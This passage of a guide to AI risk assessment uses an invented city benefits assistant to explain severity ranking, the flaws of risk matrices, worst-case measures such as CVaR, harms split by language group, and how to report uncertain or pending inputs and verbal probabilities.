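An analyst who finds such equivalences arbitrary can rank levels of severity without saying how much worse one is than the next. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) does this with annotated reports from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents. It then uses a variant of the Gini coefficient, an economic measure of inequality, to see whether incidents of a given type cluster at a few severity levels or spread evenly across the scale. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and the paper concludes that these need attention first.

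They have good reason to distrust exact scores, citing a finding that curators of the AI Incident Database often gave the same incident different severity ratings. They also report that their ranking of harms stayed stable when they changed the order of the severity levels or added errors to the annotations. But the method can only rank harms that somebody has reported, so it leaves out most lost benefits.

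To place the lost benefit on such a scale, the city could ask residents whether losing $600 is worse than having a passport number leaked. If most say yes, the lost benefit ranks higher. The city still wouldn't know whether 400 lost benefits are worse than one leak of 4,000 passport numbers, because a ranking doesn't show how much worse one harm is than another. The city can use the answers to check its own scale, but it can't multiply the ranks by a likelihood.

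### How a matrix can reverse two risks

Most organisations combine severity and likelihood in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other. Each cell has a colour or a score. If each band on both axes is ten times the one below, the analyst can add the two band numbers, because adding exponents is equivalent to multiplying likelihood by severity. Many offices multiply the band numbers instead, which distorts the ranking. A risk in likelihood band 5 and severity band 2 is as large as one in likelihood band 4 and severity band 3, since both add up to 7, but multiplying gives 10 for the first and 12 for the second.

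Even a carefully built matrix can put a smaller risk above a larger one. Wisakanto and colleagues give each combination of severity and likelihood a risk level from 0 to 9. Two made-up scenarios on their grid:

| Scenario | Likelihood | Expected deaths | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people die | 1 in 50 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 10,000 people die | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | 3 |

The scenario with 10,000 deaths gets the lower risk level, even though its expected deaths are over twelve times higher. It is 5,000 times as deadly and only 400 times less likely. But the grid's severity bands are much wider than its likelihood bands, so the scenario moves up two steps for severity and down three for likelihood.

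The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in 2008 that such reversals can be the norm. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) restate his example in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* Severity and frequency each run from 0 to 1, and a two-by-two matrix splits both into low and high at 0.5. The risk is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Suppose that more serious events are rarer, so that severity and frequency always add up to, say, 0.75.

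- Severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 are both low, so the matrix rates the risk "low". Their product is 0.14.
- Severity 0.7 is high and frequency 0.05 is low, so the rating is "medium". Their product is 0.035.

With these numbers, every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so tossing a coin would produce a better ranking. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern in many or even most uses of a matrix, because organisations work hardest to make their most serious accidents rare.

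No choice of colours removes the problem entirely. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that combinations of likelihood and severity with the same product lie on a downward-sloping curve, while the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so the curve always cuts through cells. Cox set three modest conditions: every red risk must be larger than every green one, a small increase must not take a risk straight from green to red, and equal risks should share a colour as far as the grid allows. Only one three-by-three grid in three colours satisfies them. Its left column and bottom row are green, its top right cell is red and the rest are yellow.

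On that grid, any risk in the lowest likelihood row is green, however severe it is. A city using the grid would therefore rate the faulty update green, the lowest level of concern.

### What matrices are still good for

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that could spread through donated blood in Canada. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), which is the condition under which the warning applies, but the matrix still correctly separated the medium risks from the low ones. The researchers found a reversal only after generating extra data points from a fitted curve. However, risks within the "low" category differed a thousandfold. They advise against abandoning matrices, but recommend using them as an aid to decisions rather than the sole basis for them.

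The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* guidance similarly recommends using a matrix early in a project, as a coarse way to find the most significant issues and explain them to non-specialists, but not as the only method for complex or serious risks. If each likelihood and severity band spans a factor of ten, risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100. An analyst can also make a risk look smaller by splitting it. On the city's invented scale, $240,000 in lost claims is level 3, but eight benefits entered separately at $30,000 each are all level 2. According to the guidance, experts who know the matrix may also choose estimates that keep managers from noticing a risk. The city's panel should therefore give its estimates before seeing the matrix.

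It is less certain whether matrices help non-specialists. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix correctly answered 7.6 of 18 questions comparing flood risks on average, while those who read a short paragraph answered 7.2. The difference was not significant.

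Better labels helped much more. Each band in the experiments was five times the one before, and labelling the bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4. The participants saw only one or two abstract risks at a time, so a council with a page of thirty risks might benefit more from a grid than they did, but relabelling the axes is easy either way.

Colour-coding risks can bias decisions about which ones to reduce. The Winton Centre at Cambridge found that people favoured actions that moved a risk into a different colour, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. A benefits office with the same bias might spend its money moving a risk from just inside yellow to just inside green, rather than on a larger reduction in a risk that would stay red.

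### Expected harm, large losses and the worst cases

Once the city has numbers, it can rank risks without a grid. The two invented scenarios from the start of the analysis show how much the choice of measure matters. The misstated income limits cost residents about $6,000 every month, while the faulty update has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of costing them $6 million.

| Measure (invented figures) | Misstated limits | Faulty update | Decisions it suits |
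|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss a month | $6,000 | $6,000 | Budgets; choosing safeguards for frequent, repairable harms |
| Chance of losing over $1 million in a month | Practically none | 1 in 1,000 | Insurance, emergency plans, limits the council has set |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of months | About $10,000 | $120,000 | Comparing systems whose rare failures matter most |

Expected harm is the likelihood of each possible outcome multiplied by its consequence, added up over all the outcomes. It is the right measure for choosing between a better search engine and more caseworkers, since both reduce the same kind of loss and the city wants the larger reduction. But it does not distinguish between the two scenarios.

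The chance of exceeding a stated loss makes the difference obvious, provided someone has chosen a loss that matters, and it can also be calculated for a whole year. In the earlier simulation of the main pathway, about 16% of results exceeded 1,000 lost claims. If the benefits office could handle only 1,000 late claims a year, it would have roughly a one in six chance of being overwhelmed. This measure ignores how far a loss exceeds the limit, so a year with 1,001 lost claims counts the same as one with 5,000.

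Averaging over the worst cases takes account of that size. Statisticians call this average conditional value at risk, or CVaR, and usually take it over the worst 5% of cases. In the same simulation, it is about 3,000 lost claims. The 5% cutoff is a choice, and it can dilute a rare disaster with milder cases. The $120,000 in the table is an average over the worst 5% of months, but 49 in 50 of those months contain no faulty update. The average over the worst 1 month in 1,000 would be $6 million.

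Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used this measure to compare 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models, including two of the 11, judged each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability, on scales from 0 to 1. The researchers combined the four scores so that several moderate problems add up to a serious one:

H = 1 − (1 − bias)(1 − unfairness)(1 − ethics)(1 − unreliability)

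An answer that scores 0.5 for bias, 0.5 for unreliability and 0 for the others gets a combined score H of 0.75. The worst answers all have H close to 1, so the researchers converted H into −log(1 − H), which grows without limit as H approaches 1. They then averaged this value over the worst 5% of prompts (about 45).

| Model | Average over all prompts | Average over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
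| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |

The 11 models rank in the same order by overall and worst-case performance, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better overall and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better in the worst cases. Abhishek and colleagues present this difference as evidence that averages hide the failures that matter, but for this set of models and prompts, an ordinary average would have led to nearly the same choice.

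The advice on using the scores is sounder. A buyer sets a limit for the worst-case average, rejects every model above it and treats models with overlapping margins of error as equal. A limit of 4, for example, would have left five of the 11 models. The scores don't measure how often models cause harm in the real world, and a model can get a low score by refusing to answer. The city could adapt the method by running its own test questions on two candidate systems and comparing the dollars at stake in the worst 5% of answers, counting an unhelpful refusal as a possible lost claim.

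Funding safeguards from the top of any ranked list down can also conflict with the best use of a city's money when their benefits are uncertain and correlated, as Cox (2009) points out in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*. In an invented example, a city can afford two of three safeguards. Two of them should each save 90 claims a year, but both depend on the new call-back system. The third, a better search, should save 80. The two that rely on call-backs rank highest, but they save nothing if the call-back system fails, so a city that wants to avoid a very bad year might choose one of them and the search.

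### Who bears the harm

Every measure so far adds up effects across people. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that reducing an assessment to a single figure for the whole system hides how different risks affect society. A single figure for all of a city's residents similarly hides differences among them.

The city's estimate of 400 lost claims applies the same rates to everyone. But the city has reason to expect worse results in languages other than English, because its 240 pages of rules and its complaint form are only in English. It therefore assumes that answers in other languages are wrong twice as often and corrected less often. It has no estimate of how reliance differs, so it uses the same reliance rate for all languages. All the figures are invented, and nobody has tested the assumed rates for each group.

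| | English | Other languages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations a year | 85,000 | 15,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong answer | 2% | 4% | |
| Reliance | 40% | 40% | |
| Uncorrected | 50% | 75% | |
| People who lose a benefit | 340 | 180 | 520 |
| Lost benefits per 1,000 conversations | 4 | 12 | 5.2 |

These assumptions raise the total from 400 to 520. The earlier split that gave 680 was an illustration in which the averages had to stay fixed. Here the old rates apply to English conversations, and the rates for other conversations are worse.

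Conversations in languages other than English make up 15% of the total but produce about 35% of the harm, three times the English rate per conversation. In a year, about 1 in 22 residents who ask in another language would lose a benefit (180 of 4,000), compared with about 1 in 62 of those who ask in English (340 of 21,000).

The split also changes what the city should do first. If a caseworker has time to check 1,000 conversations chosen at random, there are 12 lost benefits to prevent in the other languages and 4 in English. Checking the other languages first can therefore prevent three times as many lost benefits for the same work, even though English has the larger total (340 versus 180).

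A city can't split its figures by every characteristic, and rates for small groups are unreliable. Language is a sensible place to start because the city can identify it from the conversation. Disability or immigration status may matter as much, but the city would have to ask residents about them, which some would find alarming.

### Whether benefits to some can offset harm to others

The assistant may also help people claim benefits when they would otherwise have asked nobody. Suppose it leads 600 such residents to a benefit, 580 of them asking in English and 20 in another language. Without the assistant, those 600 claims would be lost, plus 28 lost because of the city's phone clerks. The 28 are divided between the two language groups in proportion to their conversations. All the figures are invented.

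| Lost claims a year | English | Other languages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 604 | 24 | 628 |
| With the assistant | 340 | 180 | 520 |
| Change | 264 fewer | 156 more | 108 fewer |

The total improves, while the people with the fewest ways to spot an error end up much worse off.

There is a serious case for launching anyway. The 264 households matter as much as the 156, many of them are just as poor, and they won't get money they are entitled to if the city refuses to launch. Lawmakers routinely accept this kind of tradeoff. Mantelero describes the AI Act as allowing some side effects for individuals and society in return for the future benefits of investment in new technology. He adds that fundamental rights get limited attention in the Act because it is mainly a product safety law.

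The argument against a net total is that nobody in the group of 156 receives any of the gain. A household that misses its rent is no better off because another household has paid. The UN principles, as reproduced by Shift, call for particular attention to people at heightened risk of becoming vulnerable or marginalised, which they don't get in a net total. Mantelero's later method for rights assessments likewise doesn't let good results on one right offset damage to another.

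Offsetting losses against gains is much easier to defend if the city compensates the 156 households that lost money than if the gains would merely have been large enough to do so. The city can repay a lost $600 at little real cost, since it already owed those benefits, but the households would be difficult to find because the invented assistant doesn't ask for names. No later payment restores what a person loses in an assault or an eviction, so a favourable total is a poor reason to accept those risks.

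The city should first look for a version of the deployment that avoids the trade-off. It could keep the assistant for English and offer everyone else a call from a clerk with an interpreter. If those calls went no worse than today's, the city would lose 340 claims in English and 24 in other languages, or 364 in all. That is 156 fewer than if the assistant answered everyone, and neither group would be worse off than before. The interpreters would cost money, which the city can weigh against the 156 claims they would save.

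## Stating uncertainty about inputs that are still pending

Under the invented city's latest plan, the assistant answers in English and clerks with interpreters call everyone else. Residents would lose an estimated 364 claims a year, but nobody has measured the error rates behind that figure. A council member who reads it can't tell whether it came from a thousand test questions or an informal conversation. The analyst therefore has to show which inputs are guesses, how good the guesses are and what will replace them.

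### Why an input is pending

An input can be pending for four reasons, and each calls for a different entry. The examples are invented.

| Why it is pending | Example from the benefits assistant | What to write in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | A test on 1,000 of the city's own questions, due four weeks before launch | A provisional value, the date and the person responsible |
| Measured only elsewhere | The provider's error rate on general benefits questions | The original figure, how the setting differs, and any adjustment |
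| Disputed | The share of misinformed residents who act on the answer | Each position, its reasons, and the result it leads to |
| Not measurable before launch | How many people who would never have phoned will use the assistant | The assumption, and the first sign after launch that it is wrong |

A scheduled result is the easiest pending input to handle, because the analyst knows what will arrive and when. The main danger is that the test runs late and the launch date doesn't change.

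Results from elsewhere need more care because they look final. Touzet and colleagues argue that laboratory observations of a model's outputs are unlikely to show how it will behave in other environments or with real users. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) adds that a provider may measure risk differently from the deployer and may not disclose how. In the invented example, the provider found harmful errors in 1% of its test conversations, and the city doubled that rate to allow for its local rules. The analyst should record both the 1% and the doubling, so that a reader who distrusts the adjustment can undo it.

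Final documents tend to leave out disputes. Jackson and colleagues observe that research on catastrophic AI risks usually leaves uncertainty implicit, in a narrative or a set of scenarios, even when people disagree about the key quantities. Averages also hide disagreement. The city's panel ended with guesses for reliance between 30% and 50% (invented figures), and a reader who sees only the average of 40% may assume that everyone agreed. Some disputes are about definitions. No test can settle whether a claim paid four months late counts as lost, so the city has to choose a definition and state it.

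Other inputs cannot be known until residents use the system, but the analyst can still state what the estimate assumes about them. For failures that nobody can foresee, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend adding an ample buffer to the assessed risk. For a city, this might mean budgeting more for compensation than the estimated amount.

An input can change category. Once the city schedules its own test, the assistant's error rate is no longer "measured only elsewhere". It is therefore worth checking whether an "unmeasurable" input could be measured if someone arranged it.

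### The pending-input record

Engineers often have to write specifications before all the numbers exist. In its systems engineering handbook, NASA discourages leaving a value as "To Be Determined". It prefers a best estimate marked "To Be Resolved", along with the reasoning, the work needed to settle the value, the person responsible and a deadline. A pending-input record contains the same information, plus a range, a level of confidence and the result that would change the conclusion.

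Here is the record for the assistant's error rate, with every entry invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The share of conversations in the 12-month trial with an answer that is wrong in a way that could cost an eligible person a benefit |
| Why it is pending | Measured only elsewhere so far; the city has now scheduled its own test |
| Provisional value and range | 2%, with a 90% range of 0.5% to 8% |
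| Basis | The provider's 1% on general questions, doubled for local rules |
| Confidence | Low: one test, by the supplier, on other questions |
| Who will supply it, and when | The benefits office's training manager, four weeks before launch |
| Result that would change the conclusion | Below 1%, an extra caseworker would cost more than they save |
| If the result is late | The 2% stays, still marked provisional, and the council is told |

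The quantity is often the hardest field to fill in. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) sets out the rules that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) applies to its own work. Under these rules, assessors define each quantity so that someone could determine its true value, at least in principle. "The assistant's accuracy" is too vague, because it leaves open whether to count answers or conversations, and whether a mistake about opening hours matters.

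The 1% threshold comes from a choice the invented city faces. For $60,000 a year, it could hire an extra caseworker who would prevent half the lost claims. At an error rate of 1%, and with the panel's figures for reliance and correction, 200 people a year would lose $600 each. Preventing half of those losses saves residents $60,000, which is exactly what the caseworker costs. (This counts a dollar lost by a household the same as a dollar spent by the city. A city that gives more weight to poor households would set the threshold lower.)

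American intelligence analysts have a similar duty to say what would change their minds. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies, and its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, requires analysts to state any assumption that an argument depends on or that fills an important gap in the information. They must also explain what follows if the assumption is wrong and, where appropriate, list the signs that would alter their judgement.

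Experts can also stay anchored to earlier estimates more than the evidence justifies, as Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) warn in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. If the city's test finds an error rate of 5%, staff who have worked with 2% for months may be tempted to compromise on 3%. The city can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand that the result of a test of the planned size and quality will replace the guess.

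### Why a blank does not mean low risk

A missing number can turn into zero without anyone deciding that it should. In Excel, multiplying by an empty cell gives zero, but the PRODUCT function skips it, which has the same effect as entering 1. If the invented city left the correction step blank, the first method would predict no lost claims and the second would predict 800, both without an error message.

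People also mistake missing scores for low ones. A risk with no score sinks to the bottom of a sorted risk register, next to risks that someone has examined and found to be small. Benford and colleagues explain that assessors who make no explicit assumption about an unquantified uncertainty still make an implicit one, often that it has no effect. NIST notes that being unable to measure a risk doesn't imply that it is either high or low. The register should therefore label unscored risks separately, for example as "not estimated", give them their own colour, and keep them near the top until someone scores them.

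EFSA's assessors may not describe an uncertainty that remains unquantified as negligible, minor, large, likely or unlikely. Benford and colleagues reason that anyone who can honestly call an uncertainty "minor" knows something about the size of its effect, and should go back and include it in the estimate, at least roughly.

The assessor describes which part of the assessment the uncertainty affects, what causes it, why it is hard to quantify, what the assessor has assumed about it and what could reduce it. For the invented city, one entry might read: "The assistant may change how many people call the phone line. We have no records from a similar launch. In our estimate, we assume the number of calls stays the same. We will check this against weekly call counts during the trial."

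### Keeping likelihood apart from confidence

Confidence is how well supported an estimate is, which is separate from how likely the event is. A weather forecaster with decades of records and a tourist looking out the window may both say there is a 30% chance of rain, but only the forecaster's estimate deserves much confidence.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, adopted common rules for stating uncertainty in 2010. Its working groups had previously used different approaches. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010) shows that one group mostly reported likelihood, while another mixed likelihood and confidence.

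Under the common rules, authors first grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both grades to judge their confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading a confidence level as a probability. They also forbid using "about as likely as not", which means a probability of 33% to 66%, to express a lack of knowledge.

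The form of a finding depends on how much the authors know. The same steps work for pending inputs, with invented examples in the last column:

| What is known | What IPCC authors report | The benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Not even the direction | Evidence and agreement, plus what would push it each way | Calls to the phone line may rise or fall |
| The direction only | Confidence, if possible | Answers are worse in languages other than English |
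| The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible, and the assumptions | A faulty update in about 1 month in 1,000 |
| A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence | An error rate of 0.5% to 8% |
| A probability | The probability, if confidence is high | None yet |
| A full distribution | Percentiles, if confidence is high | None yet |

The last row is correct even though the city's simulation produced a full distribution of lost claims. The simulation drew on an untested error rate and the guesses of five people, which can't justify high confidence. Under the IPCC's rules, reporting a probability without a confidence level implies high or very high confidence. If the city wrote only "there is a 16% chance of more than 1,000 lost claims," it would therefore be claiming far more confidence than its inputs justify.

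ICD 203 separates the two ideas more rigidly by forbidding analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. It gives a percentage range for each likelihood term but doesn't define "high confidence". According to the National Intelligence University, agencies have used confidence levels inconsistently as a result. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes criticism that IPCC authors applied their framework inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear.

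A small office can avoid most of this trouble by giving a reason with each confidence rating. "Low confidence, because nobody has tested the assistant on the city's own rules" is clear even to a reader who has never seen a confidence scale.

### Putting numbers on what can be numbered

EFSA relies more on numbers than the IPCC does. Benford and colleagues recommend that assessors express the combined effect of as many uncertainties as possible as a probability, using expert judgement where data are missing. They reply to the criticism that such figures are too precise by pointing out that experts can give wider ranges. An assessor who can't rule out any probability from 0% to 100% should report the question as inconclusive.

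They also warn against confusing the probability that an estimate is right with the share of people affected. Suppose the city estimates that 4 in every 1,000 conversations will cause someone to lose a benefit (an invented figure). It shouldn't call this harm "very unlikely", because 4 in 1,000 describes how often the harm occurs. It can use the probability scale to say, for example, how sure it is that the true figure is below 10 in 1,000.

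One of EFSA's calculations is especially useful when nobody knows how the inputs depend on one another. The analyst adds the probabilities that each input exceeds its limit. For example, if there is less than a 10% chance that the concentration of a chemical exceeds one limit, and less than a 5% chance that consumption of the food exceeds another, the chance that intake exceeds the product of the two limits is less than 15%.

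The same method works for the invented city. Each of its three uncertain inputs has a 5% chance of exceeding its high value, and the three high values together give 4,096 lost claims. The chance of losing more than 4,096 claims is therefore at most 15%. The true chance is probably much lower, but unlike the simulation, this limit doesn't assume that the inputs are independent.

### Grading the evidence behind a number

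Two inputs can have equally wide ranges and still be weak for different reasons. NUSAP, a notation for describing the quality of numbers, records such differences using five entries: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the assessment is an expert's judgement of how reliable the number is, and the pedigree grades the process that produced it. *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, by van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, applies the notation to three case studies of increasing complexity.

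Analysts often score the pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria. These scores for the benefits assistant are invented:

| Criterion | Error rate | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Does the number measure the right thing? | 2: general questions stand in for local ones | 4: the panel estimated exactly what the city needs |
| How much data supports it? | 2: adjusted from a real test | 1: informed guesses |
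| How sound is the method? | 1: nobody has checked the doubling | 2: a structured panel, but a small one |
| Has anyone compared it with independent results? | 0: no | 0: no |

The city has measured one input, but on the wrong questions, and can improve that estimate by testing the same system on new ones. For the other input, what residents do with a wrong answer, the city has only guesses, and improving them requires observing residents.

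Adding up the scores would give 5 for the error rate and 7 for reliance, and would hide this difference. Benford and colleagues advise against combining qualitative scores by a calculation or fixed rule without an explicit reason for that rule. The city can keep the four scores and their explanations. For most inputs in a small analysis, one sentence explaining what the number is based on is enough.

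### How thorough the analysis should be

In Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell set out six levels at which an analyst can treat uncertainty, numbered from 0 to 5. Each produces a different kind of statement about the invented assistant:

| Level | What the analyst does | Result for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Identifies the hazard | Wrong answers could cost people benefits |
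| 1 | Takes the worst case | All 25,000 users lose a benefit |
| 2 | Takes a plausible upper bound | About 4,100 lost claims a year |
| 3 | Uses best estimates | 400 lost claims |
| 4 | Calculates one probability distribution | A 90% range of 85 to 1,850 |
| 5 | Calculates several, one for each competing set of assumptions | 85 to 1,850 if the inputs are independent; 39 to 4,096 if they rise and fall together |

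Level 0 is enough if the city can easily remove the hazard. If someone can update an outdated page this afternoon, the city doesn't need to know how often it would mislead people. Level 1 is enough if even the worst case is tolerable. But finding that the worst case is intolerable doesn't help the city much, because the same is true of almost any public service. Levels 4 and 5 are worth the effort when the decision depends on the size of the risk, and level 5 is the most honest way to present a dispute that nobody can settle before launch.

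Levels 2 and 3 need careful labels, because a reader who compares the upper bound for the assistant with a best estimate for the phone line will conclude that the assistant is far worse, even if the two are equally risky.

### What readers understand by "likely"

Many organisations would rather write "unlikely" than "16%". Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, described the problem with this in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, his team had written that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the wording, what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

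Official scales were supposed to fix this, but they disagree with one another:

| Term | IPCC | EFSA | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 90–95% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 66–90% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–10% | 5–20% |

The invented city's 16% chance of more than 1,000 lost claims would be called "unlikely" on the IPCC and EFSA probability scales, but "very unlikely" on the scale American intelligence analysts use.

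Readers don't follow the scales closely either. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of the IPCC's terms on members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. People took terms such as "very likely" and "very unlikely" to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding the numerical range to the sentence brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning.

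Readers interpret probability terms more accurately when the numerical range appears next to the term. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used the ICD 203 terms. With no numerical guide, 32% of interpretations matched the official range, compared with 66% when the range appeared in brackets right after the term. A table that readers had to click on, or a note that appeared when they hovered over the term, didn't help much. A city that defines "unlikely" in an appendix should expect a similarly small benefit.

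The largest misunderstandings may concern rare harms, which make up much of a risk analysis. In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told 120 patients taking statins about two side effects, using either words or numbers. European drug rules use "common" for side effects that affect 1% to 10% of patients and "rare" for those that affect 0.01% to 0.1%.

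| Side effect | What patients were told | Average estimate of their own risk |
|---|---|---|
| Constipation | "Common" | 34% |
| Constipation | 2.5% | 8% |
| Pancreatitis | "Rare" | 18% |
| Pancreatitis | 0.04% | 2% |

Even the patients who saw numbers overestimated their risk, but those who saw words overestimated it much more. An analyst who prefers words should put the number after each one every time it appears.

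### Which input to measure first

Sensitivity analysis shows how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the result. The simplest version changes one input at a time, from its low value to its high value, and leaves the others at their best guesses. All the figures for the assistant are invented.

| Input | Range | Lost claims a year | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.5% to 8% | 100 to 1,600 | 81% |
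| Reliance | 25% to 64% | 250 to 640 | 9% |
| Not corrected in time | 31% to 80% | 250 to 640 | 9% |

The last column measures uncertainty by the variance of the estimate's logarithm. If the inputs are independent, each contributes in proportion to the square of its factor's logarithm, which the city already used to combine the ranges. That square is 1.92 for the error rate, which has a factor of 4, and 0.22 for each of the other two inputs, which have factors of about 1.6. The total is 2.36, and the error rate accounts for 81% of it.

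The city should therefore measure the error rate first. If it turned out to be exactly 2%, the 90% range for lost claims would shrink from 85–1,850 to about 210–780. If the city instead learned that the reliance rate was exactly 40%, the range would narrow only slightly, to about 90–1,730.

The test will give a range, which is enough. If the city tries 1,000 questions and finds 20 harmful answers, the true rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1% (at 95% confidence), provided that the questions resemble those residents will ask. The city can make the questions more realistic by copying them from old phone calls instead of asking staff to make them up.

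The percentages are only as reliable as the ranges the analyst entered. If the panel was overconfident and reliance could really be 3 times higher or lower, reliance's share would rise from 9% to 36%. The error rate's share would fall to 57% but would still be the largest. This scenario overstates the upper end of the range for reliance, which can't exceed 100%.

An input that the analyst holds fixed adds nothing to the calculated uncertainty, even if its true value is uncertain. The city fixed traffic at 100,000 conversations. If it had used a range of 60,000 to 200,000, traffic would have accounted for about 13% of the uncertainty, more than reliance. The calculation also assumes that the formula is correct. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from not fully understanding how a system works. The analyst can test the formula by running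 a different version of the calculation, such as the one that assumed worse results in languages other than English and gave 520 lost claims instead of 400.

*Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model-Based Environmental Assessment* describes a diagram that plots each input's influence on the result against its pedigree, which is the quality of the evidence behind it. Inputs with a strong influence and a weak pedigree need attention first. None of the invented city's three inputs has good evidence behind it, so the sensitivity figures alone are enough to set their order of priority.

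### What a measurement is worth

An influential input is worth measuring only if the result could change what someone does. The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) recommends identifying the possible actions early, so analysts can plan which uncertainties to study.

The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, when the decision-maker learns something first. To illustrate this with the extra caseworker, suppose for simplicity that the error rate can only be 0.5%, 2% or 8%. All the figures are invented, and the costs include residents' lost benefits.

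| Error rate | Chance | Cost without the caseworker | Cost with the caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| 2% | 60% | $240,000 | $180,000 |
| 8% | 20% | $960,000 | $540,000 |
| Average | | $348,000 | $234,000 |

Without a test, the city should hire the caseworker, because the average cost is lower. If it knew the error rate beforehand, it would do the same at 2% and 8%, but at 0.5% it would save $30,000 by not hiring anyone. There is a 20% chance of that, so the information is worth $6,000 on average:

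value of information = 20% × ($90,000 − $60,000) = $6,000

A thousand test questions would almost always distinguish 0.5% from 2%, since about 5 answers would be harmful in one case and 20 in the other. The test is therefore worth nearly the full $6,000. If it takes $2,000 of staff time, the city should run it, but a $50,000 study by consultants would cost more than it is worth for this decision. The test may also inform the choice of supplier or the decision to launch, which would add to its value.

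Measuring reliance would not change the decision to hire the caseworker. Hiring is worthwhile unless reliance is below about 14%, and the panel's lowest plausible value was 25%. The city might still need to settle the panel's disagreement about reliance for some other purpose.

A small office doesn't have to do this calculation for every input. It can ask what it would do if the result came back at the low end of the range, and what it would do at the high end. If it would do the same thing either way, it can postpone the measurement.

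### Weak and sound wording

The analyst can now write most of the uncertain statements in a form that someone could check. Every figure in these examples is invented.

| Weak | Sound |
|---|---|
| "The error rate is still to be confirmed." | "Nobody has measured the error rate on our own rules. We assume 2% until the test reports, and think it could be anywhere from 0.5% to 8%." |
| "Some residents may be misled." | "We expect about 400 residents a year to lose a benefit. The 90% range is 85 to 1,850." |
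| "We are fairly confident that large losses are unlikely." | "We put the chance of more than 1,000 lost claims at 16%. Our confidence in this figure is low, because it depends on the untested error rate." |
| "If the system performs as expected, the risk is acceptable." | "If the error rate is below 1%, then our best estimate is fewer than 200 lost claims a year. We put the chance of this at about 20%." |
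| "Experts disagree about reliance." | "Panel members expect 30% to 50% of misinformed residents to act on the answer, which means 300 to 500 lost claims." |
| "Effects on the phone line are unknown but probably minor." | "We can't say whether calls will rise or fall. The estimate assumes no change." |

The conditional conclusion in the fourth row is often the best way to write about a scheduled result, because it stays valid whatever the result is. But it can easily mislead. "If staff update every page on time, the risk is low" may be true even if staff have never managed to do so. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to assess the certainty of a condition separately from the certainty of what follows from it, which is why the sound version gives the 20%. The other inputs are still uncertain even if the condition holds, so at an error rate of exactly 1%, the 90% range would be about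 100 to 390 lost claims.

A true number can also mislead because of how it is framed. Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest giving both. A supplier would probably say only that 99.6% of conversations cause no loss. The city could write that 4 in every 1,000 conversations would cause someone to lose a benefit and the other 996 would not.

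### Do caveats paralyse decisions or protect the author?

A council that receives forty caveats of equal length can't tell which ones matter. It may postpone the decision or, more likely, ignore all forty. Ranking the caveats solves this, and the sensitivity analysis already provides the ranking. For the invented city, the summary needs the estimate and its range, the untested error rate, the date of the test and the result that would change the plan. The other records can go in an appendix.

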